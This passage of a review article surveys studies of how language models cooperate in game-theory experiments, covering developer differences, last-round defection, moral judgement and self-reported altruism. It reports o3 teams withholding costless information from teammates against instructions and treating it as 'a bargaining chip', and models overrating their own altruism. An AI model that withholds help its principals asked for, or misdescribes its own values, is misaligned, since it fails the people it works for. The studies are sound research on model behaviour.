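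But Liu and colleagues increased cooperation by training a small model, Mistral-7B, on a different kind of reasoning, using examples that looked ahead to the benefits of cooperation. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. Because 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, the model may have learned partly to cooperate, not only to look ahead. Even a player that does look ahead may cooperate without any concern for its partner if it has been told to maximise its own long-term reward.

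### Differences between developers

Newer models have since replaced the ones Li and Shirado tested. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including some much newer ones, on 38 games. In games where players do best by matching each other's choices, the models' success rates ranged only from 62% to 85%. Their scores for strategic reasoning, measured by tasks such as predicting what other players will guess, also varied fairly little.

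Models with similar strategic skill cooperated at very different rates. In ten games where players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Averaging his figures gives cooperation rates of about 60% for Anthropic's models, 35% for Google's and 30% for OpenAI's. But he did not test this conclusion formally, and rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54%. Differences between the seven developers account for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, while random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average.

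Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. General progress in AI can hardly explain both changes, since they went in opposite directions.

Reasoning made little difference when Affonso compared versions of the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado had found. These results suggest that the large drops in Li and Shirado's study came from its particular models and prompt rather than from reasoning in general.

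Some of Affonso's other comparisons are less reliable than they look. The cheaper models played against each other as well as against programs that followed fixed rules, but the most advanced models faced only the programs. Most models respond to how their partners behave, and Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. This may explain part of the difference between the two models. But Opus 4.6's own cooperation may also have led its partners to cooperate more, since several programs repaid it. Affonso released the study as a preprint, before peer review.

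### What the last round reveals

Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this, so we would expect a selfish one to defect in the last.

| Model | Cooperated in round nine | Cooperated in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved as a clever egoist would, cooperating while it could get something in return but never in the last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before. In studies Affonso cites, people usually cooperate in only 10% to 20% of last rounds. He suggests that the most advanced Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but he accepts that they may not have applied the usual reasoning about last rounds.

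Even if Opus 4.6 valued cooperation for its own sake, it was not necessarily altruistic. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player who cares about the partner's points has more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because the player gives up fewer points and the partner gains more. But Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in only 4.5% after its partner had defected.

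This looks more like reciprocity, treating others as they have treated you, than concern for their welfare. But a caring player might also punish defectors before the last round to teach them to cooperate. Affonso's figures combine all the rounds, so they do not show how Opus 4.6 treated defectors in the last round, when punishment could no longer lead them to cooperate.

We also can't be certain why Gemini 3 Pro defected. Game theory textbooks often use a game with a known last round to explain why selfish players defect. A model that has learned from such books may recognise the problem and give the expected answer. That answer would not show that the model would act selfishly in other situations.

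### Withholding help that costs nothing

In these games, cooperating usually reduces a player's own points. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment without that drawback. Ten copies of the same model worked as a team for 20 rounds. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces of information, and other copies held most of the pieces. A copy lost nothing by sending a piece, and it kept the piece too. The researchers told every copy to cooperate and to maximise the whole team's revenue.

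A team that always asked for what it needed, sent what others asked for and submitted its finished work would complete about 204 tasks. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 34 on average, or 17% of that number, while teams of o3-mini, a weaker model, completed 50% of it.

A team might do badly because its members would not help or because they were bad at the work. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the models decided whether to send it. In the other, the models had to make the requests, and software always fulfilled them. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the best possible result.

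| Model | Normal game | Software asks, models decide whether to help | Models ask, software always helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 teams did the work almost perfectly when the software supplied what they asked for, but they did badly when they needed each other's help to complete tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped readily but was poor at completing its own tasks.

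The notes that the models wrote before acting support this reading. Yadav and colleagues found that 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. One o3 note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The copies had no need to bargain, because each could have asked for what it needed and sent what others wanted without losing anything.

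This behaviour is uncooperative but not selfish in any useful sense, because a purely selfish player would have been indifferent between sending a piece and keeping it. The o3 teams behaved more as if every conversation were a negotiation. When the researchers paid a sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled. It rose by 83% when they explicitly told players to send what others asked for, so some of the withholding may have come from misunderstanding how to help the team.

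The results for o3-mini are also puzzling. In the normal game, its teams answered 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks, but they completed only 17% when software made the requests. If the models tended to withhold help, they should have done badly in both versions. Perhaps the many automatic requests caused mistakes or otherwise changed how the models behaved.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a team's output and the model's general ability, as measured by ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study therefore shows that a capable model can cooperate poorly, but it cannot rule out a strong positive or negative link between ability and cooperation.

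### Whether a choice shows a goal

Gemini 3 Pro could not spend the points it won and did not obviously benefit from keeping them. We call a model's choice selfish when it favours the player whose role the model is taking. To infer that the model has a selfish or altruistic goal, we would need to see its choices change as that goal would require when the consequences change.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool did not reach 120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. The researchers varied this risk from zero to 100%.

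If everyone contributes an equal share, each player ends with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 but may lose it all, which leaves each player with an average of 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. A sensible group would contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and just enough to prevent the loss when it is above 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk. Those contributions could not have been altruistic, because they helped nobody. When everyone in a group contributed an equal share, each member ended up with 20 units instead of 40.

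When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which strategy paid more on average, several of the models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet they kept contributing the same amount. They seem to have followed a habit of contributing a fair share. Someone who saw only the high-risk games might have taken this habit for concern about the group.

The wording of the prompt also affected how much the models gave. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach its target. More neutral wording changed little, but adding that only the player's own final payment mattered led most of the models that had contributed at zero risk to give less. With that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little when the risk was low to giving a fair share when it was high.

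This suggests that a model may take its goal from the instructions. In Li and Shirado's games, the prompt did not say what players should want, so each model had to supply a goal itself. A model's answer under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a stable goal. However, the study by Huynh and colleagues does not test reasoning, because they chose models suited to running many agents at once, and at least two of the five ran without a reasoning mode.

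### Moral judgement and altruistic choices

Reasoning and size may improve a model's moral judgement even if they do not make it more cooperative. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone and the model must choose whom to spare. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the people's ages, their number, and whether they were crossing legally.

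Takemoto compared the weight each model gave to these factors with the average weights from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. Larger models were closer to the human average, with the distance shrinking by about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At that rate, a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Reasoning models were also closer, especially among smaller models.

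These results support the idea that more capable models match people's moral judgements more closely. But a judgement can be wrong even if most people share it. People in the original experiment tended to favour pedestrians of high social status, so a model that gave everyone's life equal weight would have scored worse on that factor. The dilemmas were also about other people's lives, and no answer required a model to give anything up.

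*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, a preprint, compares language models' statements about altruism with their choices. Andric (2025) tested 24 models in three ways, first by asking them to sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" under other-interest or self-interest. The models nearly always put the positive words under other-interest, which shows that they interpret the words correctly and identify altruism as the approved option.

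He then gave them 17 either-or choices, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. The models chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 48% to 85%. How strongly a model linked good words with other people's interests did not reliably predict how it chose. Finally, the models rated their own altruism on a questionnaire and scored 77.5% of the maximum on average.

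Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism by about 12 percentage points. This comparison is doubtful because a questionnaire score and a rate of altruistic choices measure different things. A person who rates her kindness six out of seven is not predicting that she will put others first in 83% of difficult choices. Comparing models with each other is more informative. Grok-4-fast scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the questionnaire (89% to 81%) but chose the altruistic option less often (56% of the time to 85%), so asking a model about its values is evidently a poor way to learn what it will choose.

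The choices are an imperfect measure of altruism. Andric asked the models to advise a friend because they tended to hedge when answering for themselves. Advice to keep $100 might therefore have reflected concern for the friend rather than selfishness. In another case, the friend could swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Waiting counted as the self-interested answer, even though a weak swimmer who goes in may drown too without saving the stranger.

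Andric found no significant differences between developers, but Affonso thought the developer was the best predictor of cooperation. Both could be right, since advising a friend about a neighbour's move and playing repeated games for points are very different tasks. Andric also tested only three models from Anthropic and one or two from each of five other companies, too few to detect any but large differences.

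### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

People who use these models seldom see such experiments, but they can easily see that a model is clever. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. Participants expected a more intelligent machine to be better at moral judgement and more motivated to act morally, and this affected how much they trusted it.

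Myers and Everett regard this as a mistake, appealing to the orthogonality thesis. The thesis alone does not prove them right, because intelligence and good motives could usually occur together even if one can exist without the other. Takemoto's results also give some support to the inference about judgement, at least if good judgement means judging as most people do.

The inference about motivation has much less support. Although o3 reasons better than o3-mini, a team of o3 agents finished only about 34 tasks in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, compared with 103 for a team of o3-mini agents.
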